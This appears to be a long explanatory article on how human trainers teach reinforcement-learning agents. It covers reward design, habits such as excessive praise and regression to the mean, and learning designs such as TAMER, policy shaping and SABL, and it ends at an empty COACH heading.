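Chuang and colleagues excluded 203 dogs that had learned in fewer than 11 steps because they thought these successes probably came from luck and a misunderstanding of the goal. Their example is a participant who punishes every step and whose dog happens to walk straight to tile 1. But punishing every step is most of the faster strategy, and six of that strategy's eight possible results are under 11 steps. So some of the excluded dogs may have had the best teachers in the experiment.

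The exclusion also makes people look slower than they were. Every successful dog in the table took at least 11 steps, while the program's average of 11 includes its lucky runs. The excluded dogs were about a fifth of those that learned, and including them would raise the overall success rate from roughly 35% to 41%. The ranking of the learners would probably stay the same. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the exclusion removed between 5% and 13% of the dogs in each group.

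### Why the far-sighted dog was harder to teach

The theorem that all Q-learning dogs are equally easy to teach assumes unlimited rewards, but participants chose rewards on a slider from −1 to 1. In principle, this range was wide enough. With α = 0.9, a trainer who punishes every step can teach even the dog with γ = 0.9 with no punishment stronger than −0.3, including in the 13-step case. The limit becomes a problem for a trainer who has already used strong rewards.

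Say the trainer leads the dog away from the door by giving +1 for each step left. The first such step from tile 4 raises its entry to 0.9, and a step left from tile 3 gets the same value. If the dog later steps left from tile 4 again, the entry rises to 1.72 for a dog with γ = 0.9, because tile 3 is now valuable too. For a dog with γ = 0, it rises only to 0.99. The trainer then decides that the dog has explored enough and gives the next step left the harshest punishment, −1:

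- γ = 0: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.80
- γ = 0.9: 0.1 × 1.72 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.001

If the entry for right is still zero, the short-sighted dog now goes right. The far-sighted dog still slightly prefers left, and the trainer can't punish it any harder.

People could therefore do worse with far-sighted dogs even if they had no expectations about the learner. A short-sighted dog with a high learning rate is easier to correct after strong feedback, whatever the trainer believes about it. The success rates alone can't distinguish this explanation from the one that Chuang and colleagues prefer. An experiment could test the two by giving participants a wider slider. People should then do about as well with far-sighted dogs as with short-sighted ones if the slider's limit is the cause, but still do worse if they treat every dog as short-sighted. Both explanations favour a low γ for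 a program that beginners will train on a task like this.

### Why action-signalling dogs did badly

Action-signalling learners did well in the garden. On the four tiles, people had much less success teaching them than teaching the short-sighted Q-learning dogs, and only slightly more than with the far-sighted one. This is probably because the four-tile task requires the trainer to undo earlier lessons.

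The averaging dog allows a fairly clean test of this. Chuang and colleagues show that it is a Q-learning dog with γ = 0 whose learning rate falls with practice. The first feedback for a step counts fully, the second makes up half of the average, the third makes up a third, and so on. If a trainer always gives +1 for a step, the averaging dog's entry is 1 from the start, while the ordinary γ = 0 dog's entry goes to 0.9 and then 0.99. The two dogs therefore behave almost identically until the trainer changes the feedback for a step. Yet people taught about half of the ordinary dogs and only about a quarter of the averaging ones.

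Suppose the trainer gives +1 for three steps left from tile 4 and then wants the dog to go right, where the entry for right is zero. The ordinary dog with γ = 0 switches after a single punishment of −1, which takes its entry for left from about 1 to −0.80. The averaging dog needs four punishments, which take its entry from 1 to 0.5, 0.2, 0 and −0.14. The dog that adds up its feedback also needs four. If the trainer punished steps right earlier to get the dog moving, these two dogs need even more. A trainer limited to 40 steps can't make many corrections like this.

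This comparison is also the best evidence that a high learning rate helps, since all four Q-learning dogs had the same α of 0.9.

The task is particularly awkward for an action-signalling learner because the trainer has to encourage wrong steps to move the dog, and the learner takes those steps to be correct. In the garden, the trainer could praise the right steps from the beginning. The poor results on the four tiles show that a long memory for messages is a handicap when the trainer also has to use rewards to steer the dog. They are consistent with the finding that people tend to use rewards as messages.

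### Fewer rewards that people can understand

Using the true values as potentials can make learning very fast, but the teacher then has to specify a reward for every move in every state. People can't easily check or remember so many numbers. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) looked for schemes that give rewards in only a few states but still teach quickly.

One test used a grid of 49 squares in four rooms, with the goal in a corner. Devidze trained a Q-learning program under several reward schemes and counted the attempts it needed under each to reach 95% of the best possible performance.

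| Reward scheme | Squares with rewards | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | 1 | 20,570 |
| True values as potentials | 49 | 15 |
| +1 and −1 set by hand on five chosen squares, plus the goal | 6 | Never got there |
| Calculated rewards on the same five squares, plus the goal | 6 | 14,252 |
| Calculated rewards on five squares that the method chose, plus the goal | 6 | 822 |

The handmade scheme gave +1 for the correct action and −1 for the others on five squares, including the doorways between rooms. These rewards changed which policy was best, and the program got stuck with a worse one. Devidze's method accepts only rewards that keep the target policy best, and looks for those that make the correct action stand out to learners that look only 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 steps ahead. Good rewards on a few squares cut the training by a factor of 25 compared with rewarding only the goal,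 although the full set of potentials was still far faster.

A fixed scheme can't take account of what a particular learner already does, so *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) presents a method that recalculates the rewards as the learner's policy changes. The method favours rewards for actions that are better than the learner's current average and that the learner already takes fairly often. Skinner's shaping works similarly.

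Devidze and colleagues proved that a learner that looks only at immediate rewards will converge on the best policy after a number of rounds that grows only with the number of actions, even if the size of the rewards is limited. However, the proof assumes that the learner receives the rewards for all states at once in each round. The learner doesn't have to move between states to collect them, so the theorem leaves out the main difficulty that Zhang and colleagues identified. In simulations of two navigation tasks where learners did have to move between states, they learned faster from changing rewards than from fixed ones, especially when they started with different bad habits. Devidze and colleagues caution that changing rewards could make learning unstable.

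### When the learner is a language model

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human rater. They usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can still teach very slowly.

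Suppose a language model is equally likely to give a good answer or a bad one. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.50 ranks them correctly, but training barely changes the language model, because the amount of change depends on the difference between the scores. With scores of 1 and 0, the language model learns much faster. Razin and colleagues measure this difference by the variance of the scores across the answers that the language model is likely to give. They proved that the training time grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the cube root of the variance, so when the variance falls to an eighth, this minimum doubles. For an all-knowing teacher of a Q-learning dog, only the order of the dog's entries matters, but here the size of the gap between scores matters too.

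Experiments with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters compared several reward models, with all the scores put on the same scale. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly, but its scores had a low variance of 0.11. It improved the language model more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the language model's own answers correctly but had variances of around 0.6. For the first couple of passes through the training data, one of these less accurate reward models worked better than training directly on the scores that the experiment treated as the truth. With longer training, progress from inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner, and sometimes the answers got worse again.

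The variance also depends on the language model. A reward model may clearly separate two answers that one language model often gives, but a language model that almost never gives the better answer will rarely earn the reward for it, which is the same problem as with distant states. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, the best reward model was not the same for every language model.

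## Habits of human teachers: praise, timing and false lessons from experience

Successful trainers on the four tiles took about 21 steps, while a good strategy takes 9 to 11. These counts don't show what the trainers did differently from a perfect teacher, but researchers who recorded the rewards people gave in other tasks found several habits that slow a learner down or teach it the wrong thing. Experience doesn't always correct these habits.

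### Rewarding what should happen next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. Sophie was a Q-learning program with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. The teachers could send it a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment while it worked. Only one teacher failed to teach the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some results cover only 13 people.

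The teachers could also click on an object to show what a reward was about. The instructions described all rewards as feedback, so a reward for an object should have concerned something Sophie had just done with it. Eight of the 18 teachers gave more than half of these rewards to some other object. Fifteen teachers rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was still empty on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to use it. In interviews, many teachers said that they had been trying to show Sophie what to use next.

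Q-learning cannot treat a reward as a hint about what to do next. Suppose Sophie has just put down the spoon, and the teacher clicks on the bowl and sends +1. The program ignores the click and raises its entry for putting down the spoon, by 0.3 if all the entries were zero. Sophie gets this reward whether or not it then picks up the bowl, so the reward gives it no incentive to pick the bowl up. An action-signalling learner would make a similar mistake. If a dog has just gone left from tile 3 and the trainer gives a reward to mean "now go right", the dog takes it as evidence that left was correct.

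Many teachers tried object rewards early on and then stopped, often because the rewards didn't seem to work. Being able to click on objects may also have encouraged teachers to give hints, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would give them with a plain slider. But people react early in ordinary life too. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* points out that a child or a dog can get strong negative feedback for what it seems about to do.

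### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of each teacher's rewards to Sophie were positive. Sophie's progress doesn't explain this. Knox and Stone, citing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 paper on Sophie, note that 16 of the 18 teachers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was at its worst. Knox and Stone found the same habit in the records of 46 people who had taught programs to play Tetris or drive a car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs could not clear even ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave them more reward than punishment.

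Thomaz and colleagues suggest that teachers may have wanted to encourage Sophie. Several said they believed it would learn better from positive feedback. Teachers may also have thought that Sophie ignored punishment. A punishment lowers the table entry for a situation that Sophie has just left, so the teacher sees no effect until Sophie returns to it. Thomaz and Breazeal later gave teachers a separate button for encouragement, and the teachers then used ordinary rewards less for that purpose. Some of the praise was therefore probably encouragement, though teachers may also have thought punishment was useless.

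The timing of feedback over the session also suited the learner poorly. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session and averaged 0.77 overall, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to give less feedback as they got used to the task. Teachers said they gave more once they realised that their feedback was helping. A Q-learning program benefits more from early rewards, but its progress often becomes visible only when it starts a new attempt, so teachers had little encouragement early on.

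Eighteen people are too few to estimate the percentages precisely. They rated their experience of machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, which Thomaz and colleagues considered above average. The evidence is stronger for generous praise than for the other habits because Knox and Stone found generous praise in two more tasks.

### How generous praise keeps a learner from finishing

Giving more praise than punishment would do no harm to a learner that cared only about which action earned the most, but it can mislead a far-sighted learner, which also cares about how long the rewards continue. In the corridor with three tiles, a single reward of +1 at the goal made walking straight worth 0.81 at γ = 0.9 and pacing worth nothing. If a generous trainer adds 0.5 to the reward for every step, good or bad, walking straight is worth 2.17, but pacing forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The step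 into the goal still earns the largest reward, but it also ends the praise.

A low discount factor helps because the dog gives little weight to praise far in the future. With γ = 0.5, pacing is worth 1 and walking straight is worth 1.13, so the dog reaches the goal even with the same generous trainer. With γ = 1, a cycle with positive net reward is worth more than any prize at the goal. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), call this the "positive circuits" problem. They noticed that nearly all researchers who trained programs with human rewards had chosen discount factors of 0.9 or less, although values below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the rewards. Nobody had previously pointed out or explained this pattern.

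To test their explanation, Knox and Stone used the records of the 19 people who had taught the driving program. The car's engine was too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car had to rock back and forth to gain speed. For each person, they built a model that predicted which rewards that person would give, and trained new programs on the predictions with 15 different discount factors. None of the 19 models produced a program that could still reach the top at the end of training with γ = 1, and only one did with γ = 0.99. Yet the programs with γ = 1 collected more predicted reward per attempt than those with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the γ = 1 programs, and all five repeated much the same circuit until time ran out.

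The 19 people had originally trained a program with γ = 0, and they might have given different rewards to one that also counted future rewards. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people on Mechanical Turk train a robot live, with γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robot had to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Trainers pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it, and training stopped after the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

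The higher the discount factor, the fewer robots reached the water all five times. The difference was clear between γ = 0 and γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) and weaker between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03). Each group had only seven to ten people, so the lack of a significant difference between 0 and 0.7 is weak evidence that there was no effect. But the pattern of rewards fits the explanation well. In each group, the robots that never reached the water were the ones whose trainers gave the most reward relative to punishment. If trainers had been responding only to how well the robot did, the failing robots should have received the least praise.

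Knox and Stone then checked the rewards from all 42 trainers for positive reward cycles and found at least one in 35 cases. Half of the trainers who mostly punished had also created one. At γ = 0 every trainer gave more reward than punishment, but at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment. Some trainers had apparently adapted. One person training a robot at γ = 0.9 reported that it responded little to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

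Using only punishment solves the problem in this maze. If every step is punished, the robot does best to leave as quickly as possible, and the water is the only way out. But this method fails if the learner can end the attempt in another way. Suppose every step in the corridor gives a reward of −1, and a pit beside tile 1 also ends the attempt. With γ = 0.9, walking to the goal gives a total discounted reward of −2.71, and jumping into the pit gives −1.

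### Letting the learner start again

The generous trainer's dog avoids the goal because the rewards stop there. A designer can change this without asking the trainer to do anything differently. When the dog reaches the goal, the program returns it to the start and counts the next trip's rewards as a consequence of this trip. Such a *continuing* task has no end for the learner, whereas an *episodic* task consists of separate attempts. The table shows what a dog with γ = 0.9 would earn in the corridor.

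| Trainer's rewards | Pacing forever | Walking straight, episodic | Walking straight, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for the step into the goal | 0 | 0.81 | 2.99 |
| The same, plus 0.5 for every step | 5.00 | 2.17 | 7.99 |

In the continuing version, the dog always has another step to take, so the extra 0.5 adds 5 to the value of every behaviour and doesn't change which one is best. In the episodic version, it adds 5 to the value of pacing but only about 1.36 to the value of walking straight.

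Loops can still cause trouble in a continuing task if they earn more reward per step than the trip to the goal. In the nine-tile garden, the house would have been the better option if the far-sighted dogs had returned to the start after reaching it and kept counting rewards. A teacher who praised each correct step and gave treats at the house gave 2.5 for the four-step walk, or about 0.63 per step, compared with 0.25 per step for the four-step lap. Even a teacher who praised every step onto the path gave only 0.5 per step for pacing.

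Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task with 107 people. Success no longer depended on the discount factor γ as long as it was below 1. Robots with γ = 0.99 had the highest success rate, though the difference was not significant. Praise was also no longer associated with failure, and for γ up to 0.9, the trainers who gave the most reward relative to punishment tended to have the most successful robots.

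The far-sighted robots also coped better with changes to their starting position and route. Knox and Stone took the robots that had found the water five times and started them from each of ten squares off the best path. Of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 still found a way, compared with one of the 14 with γ = 0.9, one of the 12 with γ = 1, and none with γ below 0.9. The groups may have explored different parts of the maze during training, which could explain some of the difference on the off-path squares.

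### When the learner knows only what is nearby

Unlike most learners, all these robots had a map of the maze, and their program updated the value of every square about 40 times between steps. This is impractical in a large task, so a learner mostly updates the situations it has just been in or could soon reach. Knox and Stone tested such a learner in the continuing maze with γ = 0.99. Half of the robots that learned this way needed 250 steps or more to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the robots that updated every square.

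Knox and Stone suspect that generous praise is again the cause. Squares that the robot hasn't considered keep their initial value of zero, while praise raises the values of squares near the robot. The robot therefore prefers familiar squares, where it earns more praise, which raises their values further. It can't learn that the squares near the water are better until it goes there. Starting every value higher would encourage exploration, but a robot that tried everything would seem to be ignoring its trainer.

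This may help to explain a result from the four-tile task that otherwise looks inconsistent with the maze. The four-tile task was also continuing, since the dog went through the door and started again, but people taught only about a quarter of the dogs with γ = 0.9, compared with half of those with γ = 0. The dogs in this task had no map and changed only one table entry per step. They also had to learn the right action on every tile, not just one route, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable.

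In their last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water was. The robots that updated every square again did much better in the continuing version than in the episodic one. In the episodic version, they did worse than robots that updated mainly nearby squares, perhaps because the weaker planners were less likely to find a loop with net positive reward. Knox and Stone recommend short-sighted learners for practical use, since most real tasks are too large for a program to update everything. They recommend research on far-sighted learning in continuing tasks. They caution that different keys, instructions or algorithms might change the results.

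### Teachers who lose interest

The maze sessions lasted a few minutes, but a program called Cobot learned from people for months in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes how Cobot chose every few minutes among nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game or staying silent. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted some of the community's ordinary gestures as weaker feedback, for example a hug as a reward and a spank as a punishment.

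In five months, 254 users gave Cobot 3,171 rewards and punishments, an average of about 12 each, though a handful of people gave far more. Isbell and colleagues had expected this, so they made Cobot learn each user's preferences separately to keep a few enthusiasts from deciding how it behaved towards everyone. Many users showed no clear preference for any action. When users did show one, Cobot learned to follow it.

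The feedback changed even when Cobot's behaviour did not. Users got bored with things they had once enjoyed, and satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback. Suppose a user rewards half of Cobot's word games in the first month and a tenth of them in the fifth because the games are now familiar. The average reward per game falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A researcher who measures success by average reward would wrongly conclude that Cobot is getting worse, and so would a learner that counts silence as zero. Isbell and colleagues therefore considered average reward an inadequate and perhaps inappropriate measure.

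Timing was a problem here too. Cobot also answered users' questions, but it credited all feedback to whichever of nine other actions it had taken most recently. A user who hugged Cobot for a useful answer could have rewarded it for a remark about sports two minutes earlier. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) lists such misplaced rewards as a source of noise.

Cobot's teachers were unpaid volunteers, so their habits may be closer to everyday life than those of paid participants. But they all belonged to one technically minded community around 2000, and Isbell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could repeat the experiment exactly.

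### Why punishment seems to work

Experience can mislead a teacher about which feedback works when performance depends partly on luck. Suppose a student's test scores vary at random around 70, and the teacher's reactions have no effect. After either a 55 or an 85, the next score is 70 on average. A teacher who scolds the student for a 55 and praises the student for an 85 will therefore see scores rise by an average of 15 points after scolding and fall by an average of 15 after praise.

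The illusion can hide a real effect in the opposite direction. Suppose praise raises the next score by 5 points and scolding lowers it by 5. A student praised after an 85 then gets 75 on average, so praise appears to lower the score by 10. The same student scolded after a 55 gets 65 on average, so scolding appears to raise it by 10.

Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. OnlineStatBook's *Regression Toward the Mean* explains that its size depends on how much of the result is luck rather than skill, and that there is no regression when luck plays no part. If the average is 70 and half of a student's distance from it is luck, a student who scores 55 has an expected score of 62.5 on the next test.

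The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was telling flight instructors that praise works better than punishment when an experienced instructor objected that cadets usually did worse after he praised them and better after he shouted at them. Kahneman realised that this would happen even if the instructor said nothing. He had the instructors throw two coins at a target behind their backs, without any feedback, and most of those who did well on the first throw did worse on the second. In a passage that Decision Science News reprints, Amos Tversky and Kahneman call the instructors' conclusion "erroneous and potentially harmful". The story illustrates the error well but doesn't show how common it is.

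Paul Schaffner tested this in 1985. His participants played a teacher who wanted a boy to arrive at school by 8:30. On each of 15 simulated days they saw when he arrived and could praise him, reprimand him or say nothing. The arrival times varied at random between 8:20 and 8:40, whatever the participants did. If every time in that range is equally likely, the boy will arrive earlier on three-quarters of the days that follow a late arrival, and later on three-quarters of those that follow an early one. About 70% of the participants concluded that reprimands worked better than praise. This is one old experiment with an imaginary pupil, but the same arithmetic applies to any learner whose performance varies by chance.

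The four-tile dog, which occasionally steps at random, is such a learner. If it prefers right and the trainer punishes a random step left, the dog will go right 95% of the time on its next visit to that tile, just as it would have without the punishment. The squirrels in the game made trainers less likely to mistake this for an effect of the punishment.

Some trainers who come to rely on punishment are right to do so. The trainer who found that only the punishment key worked had a far-sighted robot in an episodic task, where punishment could keep a loop from yielding a net gain in reward. To tell a real effect from regression, a teacher can leave some poor performances unpunished and compare what follows. A teacher who reacts to every performance cannot make this comparison. If students who score 55 improve by 15 points whether or not they are scolded, the scolding had no effect.

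### Changing one's own behaviour to teach

People can also teach programs without giving feedback, by making choices that developers use as training data. Developers may assume that these choices show what the person would normally do. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this assumption in five experiments. (This is Chien-Ju Ho, not the Ho of the garden experiments.) Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

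The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. These participants changed their choices to teach the AI to make fair offers, even when they would not benefit from the training themselves. A responder who rejects an offer of $2 out of $10 for this reason gives up $2 to teach the AI. Teachers in the garden lost nothing by giving feedback, so these experiments add evidence that people will give something up to teach. They don't show whether people meant a rejection as a message or as an incentive, because a rejection signals that the offer was unfair and also costs the proposer money.

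An AI that treats these choices as ordinary behaviour will overestimate how often people reject unfair offers. Suppose people normally reject an offer of $3 out of $10 in 30% of cases, but in 45% of cases when they know they are training an AI. The AI will learn the 45% rate and may offer more than it needs to. That could be what the participants wanted, but it would be an error if the developer were trying to predict how people ordinarily behave.

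Participants who had trained an AI kept their new behaviour even when Treiman and colleagues invited them back and told them that their choices would no longer train one. The researchers concluded that it had become a habit. Telling people that the training is over may therefore not bring back their old choices. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reported that Treiman had begun follow-up experiments on people's motives and strategies. Until the motives are clearer, a developer can't work out people's ordinary preferences by subtracting a fixed amount from the choices they make as trainers.

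## Building a learner that takes feedback as people give it

Trainers often praise too much, react late and raise their standards as the learner improves. An engineer who can't change the trainers can design the program around these habits. Four designs published between 2009 and 2017 do this. TAMER predicts the trainer's feedback, policy shaping counts approvals and disapprovals, a Bayesian learner by Loftin and colleagues also learns from silence, and COACH treats feedback as a comment on whether the learner has improved. The far-sighted dogs went in circles because they were collecting praise over time, which none of these designs is meant to do.

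### TAMER: predicting the feedback

A program that learns from the score of a game has to work out which of its many moves earned the points. A person watching the program can think about where a move will lead and react within a second or so. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore assume that the feedback already takes the future into account. The program only has to learn which actions this trainer approves of, and it does so in a loop that runs once per time step:

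1. Add up the feedback that has arrived since the last step.
2. If the total is not zero, compare it with the feedback the model predicted for the last action, and correct the model by a fraction of the error.
3. Observe the new state and predict the feedback for each possible action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

If the model is a simple table, TAMER is almost the same as the Q-learning dog with γ = 0, except in how it handles silence. The Q-learning dog's entries shrink when the trainer is silent, but TAMER makes no correction, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and have left.

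TAMER also doesn't need to act at random. When the trainer punishes a bad action, the program lowers the reward it predicts for that action. Once another action has a higher predicted reward, the program tries that one. This works only if the trainer can recognise a good action. If the trainer doesn't know about the best action, the program needs some other reason to try it.

Many tasks move too fast for a person to judge each step. In one of Knox and Stone's tests, a simulated car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed that the trainer was reacting to something between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If the trainer presses the key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit. The step before it gets 25%, and each of the two before that gets 37.5%. TAMER weights its predictions for these steps by the same percentages, compares their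 sum with the feedback, and divides the correction among the steps in the same proportions. For slower tasks, it can assign the feedback to a single action.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, each after two practice runs. By the third game of the third run, their programs cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. A standard program that Knox and Stone trained on the game's score managed about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Other researchers' programs had cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the program couldn't get any better, so TAMER stopped improving early.

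The results were similar with the car, which 19 people trained to climb a hill. On average, their cars did better over the first five attempts than a standard program that Knox and Stone had tuned for 20 attempts, but the program then caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

TAMER can go wrong because it tries to predict the size of the feedback. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large number. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it one more reward for this, and it then moved forward.

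To see why, suppose the model predicts 4 for staying and 2 for moving forward. A single reward of 1 is less than the prediction, so with a learning rate of 0.8 the prediction for staying falls:

4 + 0.8 × (1 − 4) = 1.6

The agent now predicts more reward for moving forward. A trainer who gradually praises a familiar behaviour less, as people did in the garden, can cause the same problem. An engineer can reduce it by making every reward the same size and counting only one press per action.

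### Policy shaping: counting approvals

In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating each response as a vote on whether the action was right. They assume that the teacher's votes are correct with a fixed probability C, the teacher's consistency, and that a mistake on one occasion doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. If Δ is the number of approvals of an action minus the number of disapprovals, the chance that the action is right is

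C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula is Bayes' rule with a starting probability of 0.5. With C = 0.8, a right action is four times as likely as a wrong one to get an approval, so each approval multiplies the odds by four. Three approvals give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.985. With C = 0.6, the same three approvals give only 0.77. With C = 0.5, the teacher is guessing and the probability stays at 0.5.

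Up to this point, policy shaping is the basic action-signalling learner. Griffith and colleagues added a way to combine the votes with what the program learns from the task itself, such as points in a game:

1. From the program's own experience, estimate how likely each action is to be the best one.
2. From the votes, calculate how likely each action is to be right.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each action, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
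4. Choose an action at random with these probabilities.

The engineer has to decide whether a state can have more than one correct action. Suppose a program's own experience gives left a probability of 90% and right 10%. The teacher, with C = 0.8, has approved of right three times and has never judged left. Griffith and colleagues assume that only one action is correct, so approval of right counts against left, and the program chooses right with a probability of 88%. If the program instead judges each action separately, left keeps its neutral value of 0.5 and the program chooses right only 18% of the time.

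The original tests used a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher was right only 55% of the time, policy shaping learned Pac-Man about as fast as it did without a teacher. Three methods that converted the feedback into rewards did worse than learning without a teacher, although Griffith and colleagues ran them with settings tuned for a perfect teacher.

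In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested the method with 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A program then played 1,000 games using these votes, judging each action separately and assuming C = 0.7. The table shows its average score on two boards.

| Source of the votes | First board | Second board |
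|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, which Cederborg and colleagues had not expected. The simulated teacher knew only one way to win and disapproved of any other move, even one that would also have won, while people accepted several strategies. The result shows that people's votes were useful, but the simulated teacher was not a very high standard. Because the volunteers judged recordings, they also couldn't change their feedback as the program improved.

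A wrong value of C can waste good feedback. When Griffith and colleagues' simulated teacher was right 80% of the time but the program assumed 55%, the votes hardly helped. Assuming 100% worked well in those games, but it could make a program settle on a wrong action if feedback were rare. Even with the right C, a teacher whose standards change has to cancel the old approvals one by one, as with the action-signalling dogs on the four tiles.

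### Learning from silence

The Pac-Man volunteers gave no response to 30% of the actions. When Cederborg and colleagues had the program count silence as approval, it learned faster, even from people who had been told that silence would mean "could do better". But that doesn't prove that people are silent when they are satisfied. The recorded games were better than random play, so a program that treated every recorded action as good also did better than one that treated them all as bad.

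Loftin and colleagues let the meaning of silence depend on the trainer. They first presented the idea in 2014, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. Their model describes a trainer by how often he or she is silent after a correct action and how often after a wrong one. Suppose a trainer is silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones. If the learner thinks an action has a 0.5 chance of being correct, one silence changes that to

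(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18

A different trainer's silence would have a different effect:

| Trainer | Silent after correct actions | Silent after wrong actions | Chance that the action is correct, after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 20% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Mostly punishes | 90% | 20% | 0.82 |
| Does both | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |

If the learner knows these two rates, it keeps a probability for every action in each state and takes the most probable action. After each response (reward, punishment or silence), it multiplies the probabilities by the likelihood of that response and rescales them. Loftin and colleagues call this version SABL.

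The rates are usually unknown, so a second version, I-SABL, estimates them during training. It starts with a guess at the target policy and works out which silence rates would fit the feedback so far if that guess were correct. With those rates, it gives each action in each state a score:

score = a × (rewards − punishments) + b × silences

The highest-scoring actions form the next guess, and the program repeats the two steps until the guess stops changing. The weight b is negative if the trainer mostly rewards and positive if the trainer mostly punishes. For example, if a trainer misjudges 5% of actions and is silent after 10% of the actions that seem correct and 90% of those that seem wrong, a is 2.94 and b is −1.82. Each silence then counts against an action about 60% as much as a punishment does.

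To test this, Loftin and colleagues had volunteers train a virtual dog to chase rats that came from twelve points around the screen. The dog had to run towards the edge that the rat was coming from. In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numbers and averaged it.

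Silence can't explain this difference, because SABL treated silence as uninformative in that study. But SABL had another advantage. It counted only the last key press for each rat, which let trainers correct a slip, while the other two learners added up all the presses.

The second study is the real test of learning from silence. Among the 26 people who finished training at least one dog, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, and the version that ignored silence did so in 23%. These trainers suited I-SABL because most of them had experience with dogs and gave many rewards but few punishments. Over both volunteer studies, trainers mostly rewarded in 125 sessions, both rewarded and punished in 93, mostly punished in 6, and rarely responded in 3. About 85% of sessions with paid Mechanical Turk participants, who trained the same kind of dog, involved both rewards and punishments,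 which leaves less to learn from silence.

An engineer can't easily predict a trainer's habits from the program's design. Loftin and colleagues found no significant difference between people who trained a dog and people who trained a robot, or between those who trained a snake and those who trained an arrow. Making the dog cry out when it was punished made no significant difference either.

Estimating the rates does little harm if the trainer responds to everything. In simulations of a larger task, I-SABL identified what such a trainer wanted in 44 steps on average, and SABL took 47. With a trainer who mostly rewarded, I-SABL needed 69 steps and a learner that ignored silence needed 153. A learner failed in most runs when it wrongly assumed that this trainer mostly punished, because it took each silence after a mistake as approval.

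The model cannot represent a trainer who changes habits partway through. One volunteer reported giving rewards only at random once the dog had improved. Suppose the dog has estimated that its trainer stays silent after 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, and is 99% sure that an action is correct. After three consecutive silences its confidence falls to 52%, and after a fourth to 19%. The dog then drops a behaviour that the trainer had stopped rewarding because the dog already knew it. In the first volunteer study, about 85% of sessions followed a single strategy throughout, so this is a risk with a minority of trainers, at least in short sessions.

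### COACH: feedback as a judgement of improvement

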